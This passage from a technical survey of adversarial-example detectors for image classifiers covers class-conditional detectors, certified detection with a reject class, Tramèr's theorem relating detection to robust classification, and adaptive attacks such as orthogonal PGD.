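Strictly, the maximum needs to cover only changes that also make the classifier answer k, since no other picture reaches this detector. Yin and colleagues drop that condition. The maximum then covers all the original changes and others besides, so it is an upper bound on the maximum with the condition. Suppose three changes to a picture of a ship give the dog detector losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, and only the first two make the classifier answer "dog". The maximum is 0.9 with the condition and 1.5 without it. If training lowers the maximum without the condition to 0.3, the maximum with it can't exceed 0.3 either.

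This simplifies the training attack, which has to fool only one network and needs no σ to balance two goals. But the detector must also learn to resist changes that the classifier would never have passed on to it.

The bound applies to the true maximum, but Yin and colleagues train with an estimate from PGD, which may miss the worst change. If PGD found only the change with a loss of 0.4 in the ship example, the estimate would be below both maximums and wouldn't bound either. The paper says its method gives a "performance guarantee" against attacks within the budget, but the result isn't certified because it depends on PGD finding changes close to the worst ones.

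They also offer a reason why training a detector against attacks might work. The process resembles training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. In theory, the fakes come to match the real data. The altered pictures correspond to the fakes, so with no limit on the changes, they would come to match genuine members of the class, and only a picture of a dog would pass the dog detector. A perturbation budget stops the altered pictures short of that point, which leaves differences for the detector to find.

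Some of their pictures support this account. When the images were digits, attacks on the detectors produced visible features of the target digit, whereas attacks on an adversarially trained classifier produced changes that people couldn't interpret. If an attacker has to draw part of a 7 to get a 1 accepted as a 7, the attack isn't exploiting an accidental weakness in the detector.

### The distances that Yin and colleagues report

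Yin and colleagues tested two systems. The "integrated" system runs an ordinary classifier, then the detector for the predicted class. The "generative" system has no separate classifier and assigns the picture to the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejects the picture if that score is too low.

They count clean inputs as positives, so their true positive rate is the share of clean pictures that the system accepts, and their false positive rate is the share of attacked pictures that it accepts and mislabels. A true positive rate of 0.95 therefore means that the system rejects 5% of clean pictures, which would usually be called a false positive rate of 5%. A false positive rate of 1 in their terms means that every attack succeeds.

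With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean pictures, they searched for the smallest changes that would get every attack past the generative system. On MNIST, the average L2 change was 4.40 when they had trained the detectors with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel value, and 5.65 when the limit was 0.5. They compare these results with the 3.68 that Carlini and Wagner had measured for the method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The density-based detector had reached a slightly higher 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 1.1 to 1.5.

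These are much larger increases than the neural detectors of 2017 achieved, but the paper's appendix calls the distances "not precise". It was difficult to balance a small change against a successful attack for each picture, and only about 95% of attacks succeeded against the detectors behind the figure of 5.65. A search that fails on some digits may well find unnecessarily large changes for others, so the true averages are probably smaller.

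Yin and colleagues also measured each detector's AUROC when it was attacked alone, comparing clean members of its class with attacked non-members. On CIFAR-10, the ten detectors scored between 0.95 and 0.99 when the attack was limited to two brightness steps, and between 0.79 and 0.96 when it was limited to eight. This supports the suspicion that Metzen and colleagues' hardened subnetwork faced a much easier test at one step than it would have at eight.

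Two detectors trained on 40-step attacks kept nearly the same scores against attacks of up to 500 steps, but such stability can be misleading. Yin and colleagues trained two versions of a detector with a limit of two brightness levels, one on attacks that moved by 0.5 at a time and one on attacks that moved by 1. Against ten steps of size 0.5, the version trained on larger steps scored slightly higher, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.987. Against 40 steps of size 0.1, its AUROC fell to 0.885, while the other version's rose to 0.989.

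Yin and colleagues suggest that the larger steps produced noisy images that were easy to separate from natural ones. The detector could learn to recognise that noise without learning to resist a more careful attack. Gong and colleagues' detector may have learned to recognise the fast method's noise in the same way. Hardening a detector does not prevent this if the training attack always leaves the same marks.

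### A stronger attack on the class detectors

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined these detectors in a study of thirteen defences. They chose this defence because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and initially expected it to resist their attacks. The designers had tried Carlini and Wagner's method of treating the classifier and detector as one network, and when that attack got stuck, they had written a different one.

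Tramèr and colleagues found a mistake in that second attack. Once it has fooled the ordinary classifier, it raises the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, but the system uses only the detector for the class the classifier has chosen. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a dog "cat", and the ship detector gives a higher score than the cat detector. The attack then raises the ship score, although the cat score determines whether the picture passes.

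The attack on the generative system has a similar flaw. It raises the highest wrong score without lowering the score for the true class. If the scores for "dog" and "cat" both rise by the same amount on a picture of a dog, the attack's objective improves but the label stays "dog".

Tramèr and colleagues instead tried each of the nine wrong classes in turn. For the integrated system, they first changed the picture until the classifier chose the target class by a small margin, then raised the score of that class's detector. For the generative system, they raised the target class's detector score above the others, then kept raising it. They used 100 PGD steps for each target and kept the best result.

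| System on CIFAR-10, up to 8 brightness steps | Robust accuracy under the original attack | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

These figures are for a false positive rate of 5%. The term must have its usual meaning here, because in Yin and colleagues' sense only 5% of attacks would have succeeded, which doesn't fit these accuracies.

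The generative system's 37% is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. Yin and colleagues report that an adversarially trained classifier mislabels 53% of pictures at this budget, so it labels about 47% correctly without rejecting any. The ten detectors also need roughly ten times the memory and take about ten times as long per picture.

The system still had some robustness against the new attack. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts lowered the accuracy by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought it was unlikely to fall much further, because the system is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking. Worst-case training therefore seems to have removed some weaknesses, though far fewer than the first evaluation suggested.

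Tramèr and colleagues also suspected a gap in the training. Each detector learns to give low scores to adversarially altered pictures from other classes, but not to keep giving high scores to altered pictures from its own class. An attacker can therefore lower the dog detector's score on a picture of a dog while raising the cat detector's, which makes the picture more likely to be classified as a cat. The researchers suggest training all the detectors on altered versions of every picture.

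### Proofs with and without a reject class

An attacker's search can fail for many reasons, so a failed search doesn't prove that no attack would work. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) presents a way to train classifiers with a certificate, a calculation that proves no change to a given input within the budget alters its label. The certificate can also serve as a detector that rejects any input for which the calculation fails.

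This detector can't miss an adversarial example made from a correctly labelled clean picture. Suppose an attacker moves such a picture x to x′, within the budget, and the label changes. Then x is within the budget of x′ and has a different label, so no valid certificate for x′ can exist and the detector rejects it.

The detector also produces false positives, because it rejects clean pictures that it can't certify. For MNIST and a limit of 0.1 per pixel value, the paper proves an error of less than 5.8% under any attack, so the detector would reject less than 5.8% of clean digits. The false positive rate can be much higher on harder data. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of eight brightness steps, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019) reports a verified error of 67.96%. A detector that used that classifier's certificates in the same way could reject up to about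 two-thirds of clean pictures.

*Scalable Verified Training* uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 0.5, where a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest value is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4 and its highest is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4. These limits become the input range for the next layer, and so on up to the logits. If the lowest score for "dog" is above the highest score for every other class, no change within the budget can alter the label.

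The interval method is fast but loose, because it treats each neuron's range as independent of the others. If two neurons always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over the layers, so the method often fails to prove that safe inputs are safe. Tighter methods split a neuron's range into the parts where it is off and on, and check each case separately. With 20 neurons that might be on or off, this could mean about a million cases, far too many to check repeatedly during training.

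In 2021, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, extended interval bounds to a classifier with a reject class, and trained the classification and the rejection together. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, explain what the proof has to show. Let z_y be the score of the true class, z_a the score of the reject class and z_k the score of a wrong class. For every wrong class k, the network must satisfy

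min over all changes within the budget of max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

In other words, after every allowed change, either the true class or the reject class must score at least as high as k. The network might label a dog correctly after one change and reject it after another, and both outcomes count as safe. A proof for an ordinary classifier has to show that "dog" scores highest after every change.

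The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never smaller than their average. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by anything from −1 to 3, and "reject" leads "cat" by 2 minus that amount. Either lead can be negative, so neither proves the picture safe by itself. But their average is always 1, so at least one of them is always positive. The larger number is also never smaller than a weighted average of the two, so the verifier can choose the weights that give the best bound.

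The training loss has three parts. The first penalises the network for mistakes on clean pictures. The second penalises it if the worst-case change to a picture stops it from choosing the true label, as in ordinary adversarial training. The third penalises it only if the worst-case change makes it choose neither the true label nor "reject". By weighting these parts, the designer decides how much clean accuracy to give up.

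A network that rejected everything would satisfy the proof condition, so researchers have to report the error on clean pictures alongside the proved error. *Playing it Safe* (2019) illustrates this trade-off, though without a proof, with classifiers trained to abstain under attack. Their adversarial error can be arbitrarily low if they also abstain on some clean inputs.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10.

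| Limit per pixel value | Error on clean pictures | Proved upper limit on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 brightness steps | 55.6% | 63.63% |
| 16 brightness steps | 66.37% | 67.92% |

The proved error at eight steps is about four percentage points below the 67.96% for interval bounds without a reject class. But the network handles only 44% of clean pictures correctly, while the ordinary classifier of Metzen and colleagues labelled 91% correctly. At 16 steps, the worst attack adds less than two points to the clean error, mainly because the clean error is already high.

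Certified training causes much of this loss with or without a reject class, since the network has to learn weights that keep the interval bounds tight. How much a reject class can help also depends on how hard detection is compared with classification. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves a theorem about this comparison.

Baharlouei and colleagues added several reject classes to try to improve the results. The condition stays the same, except that any of the reject classes may outscore the wrong class. Adding classes alone didn't help, because the network assigned all the adversarial examples to a few of them, so they added a penalty that encourages the network to use all of the reject classes. This raised the proved robust accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST, compared with a single reject class.

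### Removing weak regions or moving them

If hardening only moves the weak regions, a detector will resist the attack used in training and fail against a different one. The logit detector clearly did this, and so did the class detector trained on large steps. The generative system of Yin and colleagues falls in between. A better attack lowered its robust accuracy considerably but left more than a third of the pictures safe.

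A direct test would compare two detectors of the same design, one plain and one hardened, guarding the same fixed classifier. Their thresholds would be set to reject the same share of clean pictures. An exact solver like Joosse's could look for an undetected adversarial example near each test picture. If hardening removes weak regions, the solver should find one for far fewer pictures with the hardened detector. If the attack used in training fails more often but the solver succeeds as often as before, hardening has only moved the weak regions.

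Exact solvers can handle only small networks, so a comparison of detectors on a larger network would have to combine a proof with an attack. Suppose the best attack shows that the system with the plain detector is safe for at most 10% of images, and a proof shows that the system with the hardened detector is safe for at least 30%. The hardened system would then be safer, and no stronger attack could change that. Certified training with a reject class comes close to providing such evidence, but it changes the classifier as well as the detector, so some of the improvement may not come from better detection.

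The test should also cover changes slightly larger than the training budget and changes measured with a different distance metric. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, for example, missed almost every attack under an L2 limit that also allowed larger changes than it was trained on. A detector with no weak regions within its training budget can still have them just outside it, where an attacker allowed slightly larger changes would find them.

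## Whether detection is easier than correct classification

Researchers turned to detection because they expected rejecting an altered picture to be easier than labelling it correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proved that the two tasks are equally hard if one ignores computing time and a factor of two in the size of the change.

He begins with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a defence labels 90% of pictures correctly under every change of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel value. The second is that a defence that can also reject pictures has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% for changes of up to 8 steps. Specialists would doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79%. They would find the second harder to judge, because no detection baselines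 have stood up for as long. According to the theorem, the second claim is as strong as the first.

### From a detector to a classifier

In the theorem, a "detector" includes the classifier it guards, so it either labels an input or rejects it. Suppose its error on clean inputs is α, counting rejections as errors, and its robust error with detection is β at distance ε. One can then build a classifier that never rejects an input and has an error of at most α on clean inputs and a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2.

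The new classifier runs the detector on the input z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier copies z's label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches for any picture within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and copies that picture's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, take a clean picture x on which the detector is robust, and suppose an attacker moves it to z, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts z, its label is right, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search can't come back empty, since the detector accepts x itself and x is within ε/2 of z. The search may return a different picture w, but by the triangle inequality

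d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So w is also within ε of x, and the detector must have labelled it correctly. The new classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust.

In a simple example, pictures are points on a number line, with a clean dog at 0 and a clean cat at 6. The detector labels pictures from −1 to 1 "dog" and pictures from 5 to 7 "cat", and rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 4, because moving either clean picture by up to 4 units never makes the detector accept it as the other animal. The new classifier searches up to 2 units in each direction from its input.

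| Altered dog at | Detector's answer | Range searched | Labels found | New classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | none | none | dog |
| 2 | reject | 0 to 4 | dog | dog |
| 3 | reject | 1 to 5 | dog and cat | either |
| 4 | reject | 2 to 6 | cat | cat |

The classifier is correct for changes of size up to 2 and can fail for larger ones, while the detector is safe up to 4. No classifier could label both animals correctly under every change of size 3, because an attacker can move both to the same point. A detector can reject that point without deciding which animal it came from.

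If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A detector can reject that grey picture, even though no classifier can label it correctly for every original.

Tramèr compares detecting and correctly classifying adversarial examples to detecting and correcting errors in a code. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because neither turns one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one. If 000 arrives as 010, the closest codeword is still 000, but if it arrives as 011, the closest is 111. Clean pictures correspond to codewords and altered pictures to noisy messages. The analogy is imperfect because engineers can choose codewords that are far apart but can't choose where photographs lie.

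### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier whose robust error is β at distance ε/2. For each input, the new detector looks for a picture within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently from the input. If there is one, the detector rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label. Its error on clean pictures and its robust error with detection at distance ε are both at most β.

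Suppose the classifier answers "dog" everywhere within ε/2 of a clean dog x, and an attacker moves the dog to z, up to ε away. If the detector accepted z as a cat, the classifier would have to answer "cat" everywhere within ε/2 of z. But the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier can't give it two labels. (This step needs a midpoint to exist, which it always does for L2 and L-infinity distances.)

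On the number line, a classifier that switches from "dog" to "cat" at 3 still labels the dog at 0 correctly after any change of less than 3. The detector built from it rejects almost everything between 0 and 6, so an attacker has to move the dog nearly 6 units. But it also rejects a clean dog at 1, because it is too close to the boundary. In general, this detector rejects or mislabels every clean picture on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The first construction doesn't lose accuracy in this way. A detector that rejects whatever a certified classifier can't certify is a practical approximation of the second construction.

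### Why a slow classifier matters

The classifier built from a detector is slow because it has to search all the pictures within ε/2. For a neural network, this search is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. People label slightly altered pictures correctly, so it was already known that robust classifiers exist.

Tramèr takes the slow classifier seriously because it needs no more training data than the detector did. It uses the detector unchanged and adds computation only when labelling a picture. He argues that robust classifiers are currently limited more by data than by computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial task that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy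 on the training pictures but does much worse on new ones, which also suggests that computation isn't what limits it.

This part of the argument is unproven. Tramèr writes that he doesn't know whether a slow classifier can be much more robust than a fast one trained on the same data, but he offers the evidence as a reason to doubt it. The doubt seems justified, though someone who thinks a long search can recover the right label doesn't have to accept it.

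Results that hold for every classifier, fast or slow, carry over to detectors without this assumption. Tsipras and colleagues showed that for some tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have high robust error at some distance ε. By the theorem, the same limit applies to detectors at distance 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2, apparently by mistake, because a detector robust at ε/2 yields only a classifier robust at ε/4.) Proofs that robust classification takes too long to compute don't carry over, because the classifier in the theorem may be slow.

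### A check on 14 published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 detectors. He estimated each detector's robust accuracy with detection and compared it with the robust accuracy of the best classifier he knew of at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the detector's estimated accuracy was higher, often by a wide margin.

Where a paper reported separate rates, he added up the rates for each kind of failure. For example, the CIFAR-10 detector of Raghuram and colleagues has a clean error of 5%, rejects up to 20% of clean pictures and misses up to 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4. Its robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. The sum can count the same picture more than once, so the claimed robust accuracy may be higher. The best classifier reached a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

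The table gives some of the other results, including those for a detector by Miller and colleagues. L-infinity distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are in brightness steps.

| Detector | Data set | Distance | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
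| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10 | at least 76% | 30% |

An L2 change of 2.9 on CIFAR-10 alters each pixel value by about 13 brightness steps if spread evenly. If Miller and colleagues' detector had a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at that distance, it could be turned into a slow classifier that labels 75% of pictures correctly under every change of up to 1.45, or about 7 steps. The most robust classifier known, by Rebuffi and colleagues, reached 30%. Either Miller and colleagues had made a huge, unreported advance in classification, or a better attack would get past their detector.

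The 30% may be somewhat too low a standard. Researchers usually compare CIFAR-10 classifiers at an L2 distance of 0.5, so a classifier trained specifically for 1.45 might do better. It would still have to more than double the 30% to match the claim.

Raghuram and colleagues' results on handwritten digits are easier to dismiss. The L2 distance they report, 8.9, is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector can reject it without also rejecting clean 8s. They used adaptive attacks, but evidently not strong ones.

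Most of the other designers had tested only static attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates for every possible attack. Some designers would reject that reading. Grosse and colleagues, for example, had conceded that optimisation-based attacks defeat their design, so they never claimed 98% in the worst case. For such detectors, the survey shows that good results against static attacks can't also hold in the worst case unless classification is far easier than it appears, though the original measurements may still be correct.

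Passing the check doesn't show that a detector is robust either. Roth and colleagues' detector passes, but Hosseini and colleagues found attacks that evaded detectors based on the same observation about noise. The size of the gap isn't a reliable guide to robustness. Feinman and colleagues' density-based detector is only seven points above the classifier, yet it failed on CIFAR-10 even against a static attack.

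### Certified detectors and classifiers

Certified figures give a firmer comparison because better attacks can't lower them. On CIFAR-10, the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues had almost the same accuracy as a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues when the detector's perturbation budget was twice the classifier's.

| Detector's budget | Certified robust accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified robust accuracy |
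|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 37% | 4 steps | 39% |
| 16 steps | 32% | 8 steps | 33% |

(The error that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published for 8 steps corresponds to 36.4%, slightly less than the 37% given here.)

Tramèr sees this as support for the view that, with current methods, detection is about half as hard as classification in terms of distance. But he warns that the theorem means less for certified systems. With unlimited time, one can certify any classifier by checking every picture within the budget, so a slow classifier with a much better certificate wouldn't be surprising. The close match could also be partly luck, since there are only two pairs of figures.

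In the same table, at a fixed budget of 8 steps, the detector reaches 37% and the classifier 33%. The reject option gains only four points because the classifier's certified accuracy falls slowly with distance, from 39% at 4 steps to 33% at 8.

### Newer results

Ordinary classifiers have improved since the survey. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, compares them using AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. In 2021, the best classifiers reached only about 67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8 brightness steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the leaderboard's most robust model, which labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly.

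This narrows the gap between detectors and classifiers but doesn't close it. The survey includes CIFAR-10 detectors by Lee and colleagues, with a claimed robust accuracy of at least 81% at 20 steps, and by Li and colleagues, with at least 80% at 26 steps. By the theorem, these claims imply classifiers with the same accuracies at 10 and 13 steps. No model on the leaderboard exceeds 75.28% at 8 steps, and robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so none matches either claim. When Tramèr made the comparison, the best classifier reached 59% at 10 steps and 44% at 13. The newer comparison also favours the classifiers because the leaderboard includes models trained on extra data, which Tramèr had left out for CIFAR-10.

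There is no such update for Miller and colleagues' detector, because the leaderboard's L2 track for CIFAR-10 covers only a distance of 0.5.

Certified classifiers have improved less. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists two methods that reach 35.3% certified accuracy at 8 steps, up from the 33% in Tramèr's comparison. These may not be the best available, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says the state of the art at that budget is a different family of methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change. The 39% at 4 steps is harder to update, because recent work, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), tests CIFAR-10 at 2 and 8 steps. The multiple reject classes of Baharlouei and colleagues have improved certified detectors too,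 so the newer figures do not clearly show that detection has become easier relative to classification.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors. Given a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4 steps, the reverse construction would produce a detector whose robust accuracy with detection is also 95% at 8 steps. The theorem also allows for a fast detector in a case where every equally robust classifier is slow.

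The theorem also applies only to detectors that are claimed to withstand every change within the budget. A detector that recognises the output of the fast gradient sign method can be useful if attackers use nothing else, but its success implies nothing about classification. The high detection rates that Metzen and colleagues reported against static attacks therefore do not contradict the theorem.

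The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to adversarial patches, which are small areas of a picture, such as a sticker on a road sign, where an attacker can change the pixels freely. Suppose one change alters a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner, and another alters a patch of the same size in the bottom right. Each patch is small, but a single patch containing both would cover almost the whole picture. The search could then lead to a picture far outside the range in which the detector is reliable.

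The result is also about classification, where a system chooses from a fixed set of labels. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some systems that generate their outputs, identifying adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the output, whereas detector designers had hoped it would be easier.

### The value of a reject option

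A factor of two in distance can make a large difference to robust accuracy. In Tramèr's tests, Rebuffi and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 66% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an L2 distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2. The reverse construction would turn it into a slow detector whose robust accuracy with detection is 66% at 1.7, where the classifier alone scores between 10% and 30%. All these figures come from attacks, so the true ones could be lower. Advocates of rejection can therefore accept the theorem and still want a reject option, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2025) give medical diagnosis and autonomous driving as examples in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*.

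Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, propose rejecting pictures the classifier gets wrong, whether or not an attacker has altered them. An adversarially trained classifier labels more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so a detector that rejects every attacked picture throws away many correct labels.

Pang and colleagues start from the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, which they call true confidence. Suppose the classifier gives its chosen label a probability above one half. If that label is right, true confidence is above one half, and if it is wrong, less than one half remains for the true label. A threshold of one half on true confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In use, the true label is unknown, so they train a small extra network to estimate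 true confidence. They prove that the separation still holds at any input where the estimate is accurate enough and the classifier is confident enough.

In their tests, an adversarially trained classifier labelled 53.6% of attacked pictures correctly. When it rejected its least confident answers, with a threshold that removed at most 5% of the correct ones, its accuracy on the accepted pictures was 57.2%. Using true confidence instead of ordinary confidence would have raised this to 88.8%. The learned estimate captured little of this potential gain. In a longer attack at 8 brightness steps, it raised accuracy on accepted pictures from 57.30% to 58.21%.

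In reply to Tramèr, Pang and colleagues argue that learning a sufficiently accurate estimate is about as hard as a classification task with 20 classes, so it should succeed on 70% to 90% of test pictures. But that range comes from ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the theorem concerns the worst change an attacker can make. They concede most of Tramèr's point when they say that an estimate that stays accurate under every change should succeed about as often as certified classifiers do.

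They also found that fooling the classifier on CIFAR-10 took changes with an average L2 distance of 0.87, while fooling both the classifier and the reject option took 3.28. This is a much larger increase than Carlini and Wagner found for the neural detectors of 2017. However, an attack counted as a success only if the picture scored above the median training picture. A system with that threshold would reject about half of its own training pictures, so a usable threshold would have to be lower, which would make it easier to get past.

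### Rejecting large changes but labelling small ones

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that robust accuracy with detection does not penalize rejecting an altered picture, even a barely altered one. If a driving system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a human may need to step in, and an attacker could cause this on purpose. On MNIST, one published system had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% under changes of up to 0.4, but an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the test digits with changes of only 0.02.

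Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction of the budget. They prove, for two classes, how much a reject option can still help. Suppose inputs are points on a number line, a classifier switches from "dog" to "cat" at 3, the dog is at 0, and the budget is 4. If the system rejects everything within 1 unit of the boundary, it still labels the dog correctly after changes of less than 2 and rejects it after changes from 2 to 4. Without a reject option, the classifier would label the dog "cat" once the change reached 3.

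A wider rejection zone protects against larger changes but also makes the system reject pictures with smaller ones. If rejecting altered pictures carries no penalty, the best width in their proof is half the budget, which gives the same result as Tramèr's reverse construction. They also show that for some data, no system can do better than their bound, so protecting against larger changes there means rejecting some pictures with small changes that the system would otherwise label correctly.

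Their own defence approximates this rule. It runs PGD on each picture and rejects the picture if a change of about 1.4 brightness steps alters the label. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that rejected about 5% of correctly labelled clean pictures, its robust accuracy with detection was 57.1% under a combination of adaptive attacks that could change pictures by up to 8 brightness steps. The same kind of adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary confidence threshold reached 50%. With changes of up to 16 steps, the defence reached 21.9% and the classifier with the confidence threshold reached 15.1%. The results hardly changed when rejecting a picture changed by less than a tenth of the budget counted as an error.

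This claim easily passes Tramèr's check, since 57.1% at 8 steps is far below the 79% that the best classifier of 2021 reached at 4 steps. That figure is also well below the 75.28% that the best classifier on the leaderboard now reaches at 8 steps without rejecting anything. Chen and colleagues' rule works with any classifier, so one could add it to the stronger model, but the gain might be smaller. The rule also requires ten PGD iterations for every picture.

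Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, write that Tramèr's theorem left the benefits of rejection unclear. They combine rejection with transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before it answers. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that this combination gives guarantees for some problems that are otherwise infeasible. Palumbo and colleagues used Tramèr's reverse construction in this setting to reduce the data that robust learning needs in theory, though their construction is also too slow to run.

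### What would settle the question

A certified detector could show that detection is easier in practice than the factor of two suggests. Its proved robust accuracy with detection would have to exceed the accuracy that any known classifier trained on the same data reaches under attack at half the distance. Current certified detectors have a proved accuracy of about 37% at 8 steps, far below the 79% that a classifier reached under attack at 4 steps in 2021.

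A fast version of Tramèr's construction would show that detection is no easier than correct classification, because it would turn every robust detector into a usable classifier. Tramèr considers a fast version implausible, at least if it works by searching nearby pictures.

A smaller experiment could test his assumption that extra computation adds little robustness. One could train certified detectors small enough for an exact solver like Joosse's, use the solver to carry out the search, and compare the resulting slow classifiers with ordinary robust classifiers of the same size trained on the same pictures. If the slow classifiers were much more robust, the fact that a strong detection claim implies such a classifier would no longer be a reason to doubt the claim.

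## How much detection survives a test aimed at the detector

Tramèr's theorem can make a detection claim look implausible, but measuring how many attacks a detector stops requires an attack aimed at it. Designers of newer detectors often run such attacks themselves and report better results than the neural detectors of 2017 achieved. The newer detectors may be stronger, or their designers may have used weaker attacks than Carlini and Wagner used on the older ones. Tramèr and colleagues gave reason to suspect the second explanation when they bypassed thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

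### What a sound test reports

The attack has to target the score that the deployed detector compares with its threshold. If a detector adds two scores, an attack that lowers only one of them may leave the sum high. That failure is weak evidence that the detector is robust, because the attack targeted the wrong score.

The test also needs a stated limit on how much the attacker can change each input. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the limit for which its designers had claimed security, because succeeding with larger changes wouldn't have disproved the claim.

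Designers should also report results at a low false positive rate. A detector that rejects 5% of all pictures at random stops 5% of attacks, so a useful detector must reject a larger share of attacks than of clean pictures. AUROC doesn't show how well a detector does this at a low false positive rate, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

The hardest part is showing that the attack searched properly. Adding more steps should eventually make little difference, and Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. Raising the limit on how much the picture can change should never make an attack less successful, because every change allowed under the lower limit is still allowed. With no limit, an attacker can replace the picture with a clean one from another class, which a detector with a 5% false positive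 rate accepts 95% of the time. An unlimited attack that succeeds far less than 95% of the time against this detector is therefore not working.

### How a poor objective wastes the budget

The usual adaptive attack minimises a weighted sum of a classifier term and a detector term. Suppose the classifier term is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and the detector term is a score that is positive when the detector rejects the picture. The attack succeeds if both terms are negative.

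| Altered picture | Lead of the true label | Detector's score | Sum with equal weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −6 | −5 | correct label, so the attack fails |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 | wrong label and accepted |

With equal weights, the attack selects A, which fails, over B, which succeeds. If the detector's score is given a fifth of that weight, the sums become −0.2 for A and −1.2 for B, and the attack selects B. A designer who tries only equal weights might conclude that the detector is robust.

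In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) use the term "perturbation waste" for when an attack uses some of its allowed change to a picture on a goal it has already met. Nobody knows in advance how heavily to weight each goal, and the right weight may differ between pictures or change during the search for a single picture.

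### Orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two attacks that need no weight to balance the classifier's loss against the detector's. One of them, Selective PGD, targets the detector at each step if the classifier already gives the label the attacker wants, and otherwise targets the classifier. But the classifier's and detector's gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the one before.

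Orthogonal PGD avoids this by removing from each step the part that would change the other network's score. If c is the direction that best fools the classifier and d is the gradient of the detector's score, a step on the classifier goes in the direction

c − ((c · d) / (d · d)) d

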